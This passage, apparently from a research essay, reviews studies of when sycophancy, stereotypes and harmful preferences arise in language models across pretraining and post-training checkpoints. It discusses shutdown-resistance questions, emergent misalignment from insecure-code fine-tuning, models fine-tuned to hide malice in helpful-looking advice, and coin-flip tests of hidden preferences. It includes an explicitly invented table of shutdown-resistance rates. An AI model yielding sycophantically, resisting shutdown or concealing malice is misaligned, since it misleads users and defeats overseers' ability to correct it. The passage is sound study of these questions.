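Two other measurements fit this interpretation. When the user gave an opinion in the opening message, before any verdict, deference stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 across the change. The model already followed opinions that came with the question, and midtraining increased its response to a user who replies. At step 2,000, bare challenges had no more effect than the idle remark (−0.03), but by step 4,000 they had more (0.17).

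K2-Horizon 3.7B, by contrast, already capitulated and deferred at its first measured checkpoint, and neither tendency showed a sustained trend across 53 checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. Its pretraining corpus contains millions of conversations, so this is roughly what one would expect if models learn to yield from conversational text.

Apertus 8B is harder to explain. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, yet its capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through pretraining and was 0.10 in the base model. It then rose to 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.30 in the released model. Perhaps the pretraining data had too little instruction-style text, or the wrong sort, but this is a guess because Huang and Cai did not vary the data.

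All three models learned to predict the next token. If that objective alone produced a tendency to agree, the tendency should have appeared at similar points in each model's training, but it didn't. This counts against a disposition that emerges from the objective alone and favours explanations based on the training data. It does not decide between mirroring and persona simulation, because adding chat transcripts changes both how often certain text appears and which characters appear in it. The jump in Olmo also coincides with midtraining's new learning-rate schedule, and only a run with the same schedule but no instruction data would show whether the instruction data was responsible.

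Post-training then increased capitulation in some models and reduced it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change from base to released model was 0.11. Olmo 3's ordinary assistant capitulated less than its base model, while the reasoning version capitulated more.

### Which questions a model yields on

Huang and Cai also tested whether a checkpoint's item map, the record of how much it yields on each account, predicts another checkpoint's map across 240 moral accounts. A simple correlation would mislead, because checkpoints may agree only about which verdicts are unstable without any pressure. They therefore first predicted the target map from the source checkpoint's unpressured responses, then added the source's map and measured the improvement:

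I = 1 − E(responses and map) / E(responses)

E is the sum of squared errors on accounts left out when fitting the prediction. A value of 0.1 means the map removes a tenth of the remaining error, and a value of 1 means it removes all of it.

In the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 pretraining sequences, the median improvement between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.01 to 0.13. The accounts that made one checkpoint yield unusually easily were therefore poor predictors of which accounts would do so at the next. K2-Horizon's midtraining was the exception, with medians of 0.60 for the 3.7-billion-parameter model and 0.43 for the 7-billion one. Within the post-training of Olmo and Tülu 3 (a set of openly documented assistants built on Llama 3.1), the values ranged from 0.65 to 0.99.

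Sampling noise can't explain the low figures, because Huang and Cai read probabilities directly. Controlling for unpressured responses explains some of them. In released models, those responses account for a median of 71% of the differences between moral accounts, so the comparison covers only the smaller remainder, which is easier to disturb. The training loss also does little to determine which accounts are most sensitive, because few documents in an ordinary web corpus show a user disputing a verdict about peanuts. Training on other text could easily change their order. K2-Horizon's corpus has far more conversations, which may be why its map is steadier.

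The learning rate may matter too. Late in Olmo's midtraining, the map at step 40,000 predicted the map at step 45,000 with a value of 0.68, and that map predicted the one at the end of the stage with a value of 0.90. But the map at the end of the stage predicted the one at the first checkpoint of the next stage with a value of only 0.09. A learning rate that fell toward the end of one stage and was reset at the start of the next would produce this pattern, although Huang and Cai did not isolate a cause.

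The base model's map does have some predictive value, however. Five versions of Olmo 3 7B were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and the base model's map predicted theirs with values from 0.33 to 0.94. With the usual training, the connection mostly disappears. Across 29 lineages, the median for predicting the released model from its base was 0.03. Two assistants built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave very different results. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant.

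All three explanations predict that the same prompts will remain sensitive while the data mix stays fixed, but in most of these sequences they don't. This counts least against mirroring, which makes no clear prediction for prompts unlike anything in the corpus. A network with a preference for pleasing users about particular subjects should have yielded on the same accounts each time, so the result is evidence against that kind of preference. It is weaker evidence against a standing bias, which would shift every account equally on the maps' log-odds scale and leave only noise to distinguish one account from another.

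How the prompt presents the exchange also matters. Every post-trained checkpoint yielded less when Huang and Cai turned the dialogue into a story about a third person. For the Olmo 3 7B base model and its assistants, maps from the narrated versions correlated with those from dialogue at only −0.30 to 0.47. Mirroring and persona simulation both allow for such a change in results, but a uniform bias in the network should have been less sensitive to the presentation.

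*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) seems to find more continuity. It scores answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning on harmful data, and reports significant correlations between the two sets of scores in 60% to 85% of the retrained models on its two larger question sets. But with 1,414 questions, a correlation as weak as 0.07 meets the paper's significance threshold of 0.01. The paper also starts with instruction-tuned models, whose maps tend to be stable in Huang and Cai's data as well.

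### Other tests of yielding

Some researchers find much less yielding in base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

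push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the log probabilities by at least the original gap between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, while its post-trained version gives them 98% and 1%. The gaps in log probability are 2.1 and 4.6. A shift of 3 changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, although the suggestion affected both equally. Post-training multiplied the typical gap in this study's models by about two to twenty. A model can therefore change its answer less often because it is more confident, even when suggestions influence it no less than before.

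Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further for a professor than for a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao's team measured ten such differences on four datasets, in each base model and its released descendant, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of the effect came from just mentioning an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. This could happen without any wish to please, if the model repeats what it has just read or has learned from ordinary documents that an answer someone mentions is often right.

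The result was different when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that the team could measure usually kept a correct answer, abandoning at most 20% at nearly every level of certainty. Released models abandoned more than half of their low-certainty answers and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches models to defer to claims, while their tendency to give in during conversation comes from post-training.

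This partly conflicts with Huang and Cai, who find both before post-training in most lineages. The designs differ enough to explain some of the gap. In the multiple-choice study, a model defends a correct answer that it chose itself, whereas in the moral study it defends a verdict that someone else wrote and that it may not share. The base models were also swayed more when the user named an alternative. In that case, the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half of its answers, regardless of how confident it had been, while the Mistral base model kept the answers it was most confident in. Three base models are too few to establish that capitulation is generally absent before post-training.

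In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B at each stage of training and found that the results depended heavily on the benchmark.

| Test | Base models | After supervised fine-tuning | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
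| Flatters or avoids confronting a user who wants advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

Base models score highest on the test with objections and lowest on the other two. Part of their high score may come from instability, which that benchmark can't rule out because it has no idle remark for comparison. Rates can also change unexpectedly between the stages in the table. SmolLM3's rate on the test with objections was 66% for the base model, 24.5% after a further round of midtraining and 53% after supervised fine-tuning.

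To find the source of sycophancy in the training data, Yang's team also extracted a sycophancy direction from each released model and measured how strongly samples of its training text activated it. For Olmo 3, where zero is the average, pretraining text scored −0.077, midtraining text −0.021, fine-tuning answers 0.052 and preference data 0.066. The rise at midtraining matches the jump that Huang and Cai found there, as expected if the data caused the sycophancy. However, the highest-scoring datasets were full of words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the scores may partly reflect how friendly the text is. If so, pretraining text would score low whether or not it taught a model to be sycophantic.

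### Stereotypes and graver harm

Comparable series for toxic text or misaligned choices are hard to find, even for Pythia and OLMo, whose checkpoints are public. Tice and colleagues come closest for misaligned choices, but they compare finished base models with their post-trained versions and don't track how the score changes during pretraining.

Earlier work on gender bias used smaller models. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) followed a small recurrent network as it trained on English Wikipedia. The network's representation of gender went through distinct phases and became increasingly concentrated in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. Altering those vectors could then reduce bias in a later task. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found such fluctuations in BERT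 and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words. Mirroring can explain why a model gradually learns an association from a fixed corpus. Large fluctuations are harder to explain on any account and are another reason to distrust a single checkpoint.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B only from the end of pretraining onward, and divides the bias it measures into two parts. The part it calls deep was 9.8% in the pretrained model, 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.6% at the end of post-training. The shallow part rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9%. The deep part persisted through large changes in the training data, as the emergent disposition account predicts. But an association repeated throughout trillions of tokens could also persist if later data never contradicted it. Without earlier checkpoints, nobody can tell whether the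 deep part appeared suddenly or built up with exposure.

For graver harm, the most detailed series comes from fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learning to write insecure code had completed 93% of that learning, on average, before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding performance. If the first insecure programs had been enough to make a malicious character probable, broad misalignment should have appeared sooner. Persona simulation could still explain the delay if the character was becoming more probable all along but didn't yet dominate the output. Measuring the probability of harmful answers at each step, and not only the answers themselves, would test this.

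### Where yielding is a poor stand-in

The best series on behaviour therefore concerns yielding, which differs from threats and deception in ways that limit what it can show about them. Yielding requires a user who objects and an assistant who has taken a position. Most web pages contain neither, which may explain why yielding appeared so late in Olmo. Insults, however, are common in the web text that models see from the first day of training. If toxic output comes from the data, it should appear as soon as the model can write sentences, even though yielding appeared late.

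Yielding to the user is also sometimes right, and some of the reversals that Huang and Cai count are corrections. Even when the user is wrong, it is sensible, in moderation, to treat a confident statement as evidence. It would be strange to say the same of a threat or a poisoning.

The persona vectors suggest that the traits also differ inside the network. The directions for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during Olmo's pretraining, while the sycophancy direction stayed close to where it began. The evil continuations also described more harm done for pleasure as training went on. Researchers who track when a model becomes sycophantic may therefore learn little about when it becomes cruel.

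These tests provide the least evidence about goals. They are a reasonable way to look for a standing bias towards agreement, because such a bias would raise capitulation. But a network that sought power or resisted shutdown would have no particular reason to change its verdict about a batch of cookies, so neither a low nor a high rate of capitulation would show whether it had such goals.

The evidence is also uneven for a practical reason. A test of yielding needs only the probabilities of two words, and the effect is often large. Severe harm is rare and appears in free text. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 completions per checkpoint, so covering 741 checkpoints would take 1.7 million for each kind of speaker. A study could use less compute by writing matched harmful and harmless continuations for villains, neutral speakers and kind ones, then comparing the probabilities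 that a few dozen checkpoints assign to them.

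## Whether the harmful tendency stays when the character changes

An experimenter can also change which character is speaking without changing the network or its training data. Harmful text that comes from simulating a character should change with the character, while a tendency of the network's own should remain. Such a tendency might also appear in text that doesn't record anyone's speech or decisions, such as the result of a coin toss.

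Similar behaviour in several characters isn't enough to show that the model has a goal of its own. Nearly everyone in fiction would rather live than die, so a model that writes ten characters who try to stay alive may just be portraying each of them accurately. Characters whose descriptions rule the behaviour out provide a better test.

### Questions put to an "Assistant"

In an early test case, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had a language model write questions about topics such as shutdown and agreement with the user. They put these questions to pretrained models and to assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretrained models mostly favored the same answers as the assistants, but less strongly, with scores closer to chance. Larger models generally showed these tendencies more strongly. This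 looked like evidence that pretraining alone produces worrying tendencies.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that the tendencies belonged to a character. The prompts labelled the question "Human" and the answer "Assistant", so a pretrained model was predicting what the assistant in such a transcript would say. With another prompt, the same model could write a character who answered differently. A model that could only write characters with strong goals of their own would predict text poorly, since many of the people who write it aren't like that. For nostalgebraist, the important question was whether the behaviour appears in nearly all the characters one might want to simulate.

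Perez's team replied that their prompt didn't describe the assistant as helpful, honest or anything else. The pretrained model therefore had to average over the assistants it might be simulating, and the score measured what fraction of them showed the behaviour. They found it concerning that such a bare prompt produced these answers. They conceded that they had tried only one prompt and could have attributed the behaviour to the model and the prompt together.

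After that concession, the two sides mostly agreed. Both treat the score as an average over possible assistants, which is close to the alignment prior that Tice and colleagues later defined for a base model acting as a particular persona. A high score matters because developers build products from the assistant character, but it is only weak evidence of what the model would write as other characters.

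### What would have counted against the objection

Defenders of this objection could attribute every new result to another character, but nostalgebraist's own criterion rules that out, because it implies that the behaviour should be rare in characters who have no reason for it. For shutdown, the other characters must include some that aren't people, because people can't be switched off. The invented figures below show how often a model might write a line resisting shutdown.

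| Speaker | If the character decides | If the network has the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistant", with no description | 60% | 60% |
| Ship's computer, afraid of being switched off | 85% | 85% |
| Library catalogue, indifferent to being switched off | 5% | 50% |
| Engineer with orders to switch off a faulty machine | 10% | 45% |

Perez's team measured only the case in the first row, where the two explanations agree. A result like 50% for the indifferent catalogue would have been strong evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, provided that human authors rarely write such a machine as resisting.

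The closest test on a base model concerns cruelty. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 base model opposite descriptions of Alex, both continuations fitted their descriptions in 72% of pairs. A strong pull towards cruelty would have made many of the continuations about a kind Alex cruel. The result is consistent with the objection, but the test is weak, because a slight pull could explain some of the remaining 28%, and cruelty differs from resisting shutdown.

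One reader of the paper ran a small test of OpenAI's models, using several hundred of the questions about agreement with the user. On questions about language-processing research, the base models curie and davinci agreed with the user 48% and 49% of the time, which is about what chance would give. A third base model, code-davinci-002, agreed 57% of the time. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed 95% and 93% of the time. Perez's team had found clear sycophancy in Anthropic's large pretrained models. If predicting text were enough to make a large model sycophantic, OpenAI's base models should have shown it too. The difference is likely due in part to the text the models were trained on, although the two companies' models also differ in other ways.

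Another reader reworded a question about shutdown for text-davinci-003. The new version described a system that kept crashing and a redesign that would probably make it more useful, and asked for advice instead of a feeling. The model recommended the redesign but still wouldn't say it felt fine about it. A preference for staying on should have affected the advice too. This was a single prompt on a model that had already been post-trained, so it illustrates the problem with such questions but settles little.

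A third reader noticed that the assistant-trained models claimed abilities they lacked, such as handling images. Those claims fit the popular idea of a clever AI much better than they fit the models themselves. One would expect a model playing an AI character to make this mistake.

### A coin toss in the user's message

All these questions call for a character's opinion. Marks and colleagues devised a coin-flip test in which the model instead predicts which of two tasks a coin will select, an outcome nobody in the text controls. The user's message stops just before the result, so the model is writing the user's words, not the assistant's.

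The 50 prompts pair five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers with five that it dislikes, which all ask for help with serious crimes or mass harm. For each prompt, Marks and his co-authors computed

P(preferred outcome) / [P(heads) + P(tails)]

In the prompt where the model gave heads 88% and tails 1%, heads received 99% of the probability assigned to the two outcomes. The post-trained model favoured its preferred tasks across the whole set, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

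Distribution mirroring and persona simulation both predict the base model's result, since a person reporting a fair toss is about as likely to report heads as tails. A network with a preference for the dangerous tasks should have favoured them, so the result is evidence against such a preference. The post-trained model's skewed results strengthen this evidence because they show that the test can detect a preference when one exists.

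However, the test would miss a standing bias towards harmful wording. A base model could treat every coin as fair and still write too many insults. "Heads" and "tails" are both harmless words, so the bias would not affect the choice between them unless the network looks ahead to the task that the coin selects.

### The same test on open models

The original result came from one company's model, which outsiders can't examine. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The new version pairs ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and presents each pair in four arrangements, varying which task comes first and which side of the coin goes with it. That makes 400 prompts per model. The score is

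bias = P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)

with the two probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. A fair coin gives a bias of 0, and certainty about the harmless outcome gives 1. The arrangements stop a liking for one word from affecting the score. A model that always gives heads 70% will give the harmless outcome 70% in half the prompts and 30% in the other half, so its average bias is zero.

The base models' bias stayed near zero at every size, except in the largest Qwen model, which had a mild bias towards the harmless task. The post-trained models varied a good deal. In six that Nguyen examined more closely, the bias ran from 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, so they gave the harmless outcome a probability between 54% and 83%.

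Within each family, the bias of the post-trained models tended to grow with size, although the 4-billion-parameter Gemma was slightly biased in the opposite direction. This trend doesn't show how the bias changes during training, because a small model is not an early checkpoint of a large one. Each has finished its own training run, and they differ in how much they can represent. The mild bias in the largest Qwen base model therefore doesn't show that such a bias develops late in pretraining. It may come from chatbot text in the corpus, which a larger model could have learned from more thoroughly, but Nguyen did not vary the training data.

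The base model for OLMo 3.1 32B had a bias of 0.10, and supervised fine-tuning left it about the same. The bias rose to 0.40 after preference optimisation, which means a 70% chance of the harmless outcome. A parallel OLMo model, built for reasoning, went through the same kinds of training but stayed near the base value throughout. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, while the ordinary assistant's data compared chat replies. The bias therefore seems to come from training on how an assistant should behave, not from preference optimisation in general.

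### A preference in the middle of a base model

Nguyen also examined the OLMo models' internal activations with the logit lens, a method that turns the activations at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In the base model, the bias towards the harmless task rose to 0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the network, then fell to 0.10 in the final layers. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this internal bias. Preference optimisation created a larger one, which peaked at about 0.60 and mostly remained at the output.

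This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a preference inside a base model, and the preference is for harmless tasks. But it may be ordinary prediction, because people ask for help with homework far more often than with an atrocity. The network may first favour the outcome that leads to the more common request and only then adjust for the coin. The preference could also come from the assistant text in the model's midtraining data. The readings are approximate, because training never required the middle layers to produce a final prediction.

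The finding still matters for method, because supervised fine-tuning changed the network's internals while its output stayed almost the same. Someone who tested only the outputs before and after fine-tuning would have concluded that nothing had happened.

### Tendencies that leak from one character

Two of Nguyen's results tie the bias in post-trained models to the assistant's character, even though the bias appears in the user's message, where the assistant isn't speaking. Because it appears when someone else is speaking, it might otherwise seem to be a tendency of the network.

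Nguyen asked six models directly which task in each pair they would rather perform. They picked the harmless task every time, but with varying confidence. The harmful tasks they rejected most confidently also tended to bias the coin most, with a correlation of 0.62 across the six models.

The other result comes from models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which makes an assistant broadly misaligned. In Llama 3.1 8B, the financial and sporting advice reversed the bias, to −0.17 and −0.14, and the medical advice removed it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the financial or sporting advice reduced the bias from 0.62 to about 0.11 but did not reverse it. The users in the fine-tuning data made ordinary requests, so the models had no new reason to expect harmful ones. The fine-tuning had changed the assistant, and the predictions about the coin changed with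 it.

Nguyen considers whether the original bias could instead come from what models learn about users in post-training. Safety data contains many malicious requests, so a model that learned about users from it should predict the harmful task more often, but the bias is in the opposite direction.

A tendency that appears outside a character's lines can therefore still depend on that character. Nguyen leaves open whether the character has spread into an otherwise neutral predictor or post-training has changed the predictor so much that the two can no longer be separated. Training models to play other distinct characters, then checking whether the coin's outcomes match each character's preferences, might help to decide.

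Base models need a different version of the test, because they have no such favoured speaker. The coin could decide what one stranger in a story asks of another, with a kind narrator in half the stories and a cruel one in the rest. If the model is simulating a persona, the results may differ between the two narrators, whereas a preference of the network's own should tilt the coin the same way in both. Nguyen hasn't yet tried a version in which the coin toss concerns third parties.

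### One scale for several characters

A model may use some of the same internal machinery to evaluate options for characters with opposite tastes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues looked for such machinery in two post-trained models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. Each model repeatedly chose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much the model valued each task, then trained a linear probe to predict those values from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the estimated values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

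They then gave Gemma a series of personas. A probe trained on the default Assistant made predictions that correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (0.24), even though the two personas' preferences correlated negatively (−0.15). A probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have done worse than chance. For every pairing among seven personas, including the Assistant, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their preferences could explain.

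The probe gave a similar result on harmful and harmless replies. Gemma's harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than its harmless ones with the default Assistant, but 1.15 points higher with the evil persona. Another probe was trained on a separate text-encoding model, so it could use the content of the conversation but not Gemma's activations. That probe scored harmful replies lower in both cases.

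Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma along the probe's direction, adding it at one task and subtracting it at the other. Averaged over six personas, this moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended writing, the same steering made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was.

That last result shows why characters can share a direction without sharing preferences, just as two film critics can use the same five-star scale and disagree about every film. The direction seems to represent roughly how favourable an option is to the current speaker, so the options it marks as favourable change with the speaker. This fits easily with persona simulation, since a network that has to portray many people would be more efficient if it evaluated their options in a similar way.

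If the network were a single agent with its own goals playing every persona, as views at the shoggoth end of the range suppose, the personas' preferences might all shift towards that agent's. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common shift and found no clear evidence of one. They tested only a few personas, so they could have missed a weak shift, or a goal that doesn't affect everyday tasks. Finding a common shift wouldn't have shown that the network had its own goals, because most characters prefer some of the same things.

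The sharing also has limits. In Qwen, a probe trained on the default Assistant was essentially useless for predicting the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa. None of the steering methods the researchers tried worked on Qwen. But in a smaller Llama model, the probe did transfer to fine-tuned characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may have to represent different characters' preferences in the same space, while a larger one can keep them separate.

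### From assistants back to base models

None of this work on shared preferences used a base model, and post-training could have caused the sharing. When someone tells a trained assistant to be evil, the result may be the Assistant playing a villain, so the villain would naturally use the Assistant's way of valuing things. A base model has no default character to play the villain. The failure with the fine-tuned sadist fits this explanation, because fine-tuning replaced the Assistant instead of asking it to play a part. The success with Llama's fine-tuned characters counts against it, although those characters also started out as an assistant.

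To repeat the experiment on a base model, researchers would have to drop the instructions. They could instead write a third-person story in which two people each come to a choice between two tasks, and estimate each person's preferences from the model's probabilities. They would also have to keep the format fixed, since Huang and Cai's item maps changed when the same exchange was rewritten as a story. If a probe trained on one person then predicted the other's choices, the shared scale would have come from pretraining.

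Post-training can remove tendencies as well as create them. For example, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the OLMo base model's internal bias. A harmless assistant may therefore have been trained from a harmful base model.

### Alignment by default

Some writers think base models have a general tendency toward good behavior. In the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, Harry Law argues that post-training works because it "selects over a normative prior already generated by pre-training". In his view, a model inherits a disposition to be aligned from its training texts and keeps it when developers turn the model into an agent. His claim is about how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and he accepts that a bad actor could still turn a well-behaved model into a weapon.

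Law uses the word "disposition" for a tendency that comes from the data, not for an emergent disposition. Most text about fraud disapproves of it, and most writers are not criminals, so mirroring and persona simulation could both produce a mild default. Under either explanation, a villain would also stay villainous. If so, whether a given base model is "aligned by default" has no single answer, because the default depends on which character the prompt suggests.

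*Base LLMs refuse too* found refusals in base models, which seems to support Law, but the result depends on how the refusals were scored. The program always took the most probable next token and counted a completion as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The 48% figure is therefore the share of harmful requests for which the most probable text began with a refusal, not the probability that the model refuses. A model that refuses 51% of the time under ordinary sampling could get the same score as one that refuses 99% of the time. "As an AI" is also a chatbot phrase, so some of these refusals may come from assistant text in the corpus rather than from the moral views of people in general.

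*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* takes the opposite side, in response to the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso's argument that language models already resist dishonesty and harm without explicit training. Using self-reports from 22 models, it concludes that developers train models towards alignment and that models would not reach it by themselves. nostalgebraist's objection applies here too, because a self-report comes from a character. What a trained assistant says about the kind of AI it would like to be may reveal little about the network before it learned to play that character.

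The dilemmas that Tice and colleagues wrote are more useful here because they were given directly to base models. The model trained on unfiltered text did little better than guessing, which doesn't support the idea that AI characters have a strong tendency to behave well by default, at least in a model of that size. The model trained without text about AI did better, which suggests that this text counteracted whatever the unfiltered model had learned about how to behave from the rest of the corpus.

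The near-zero bias in most base models' coin flips doesn't add to the evidence against Law's view. Decent people report a coin toss honestly even when they dislike the result, so a model that had learned from them would treat the coin as fair even if its values favored the harmless task.
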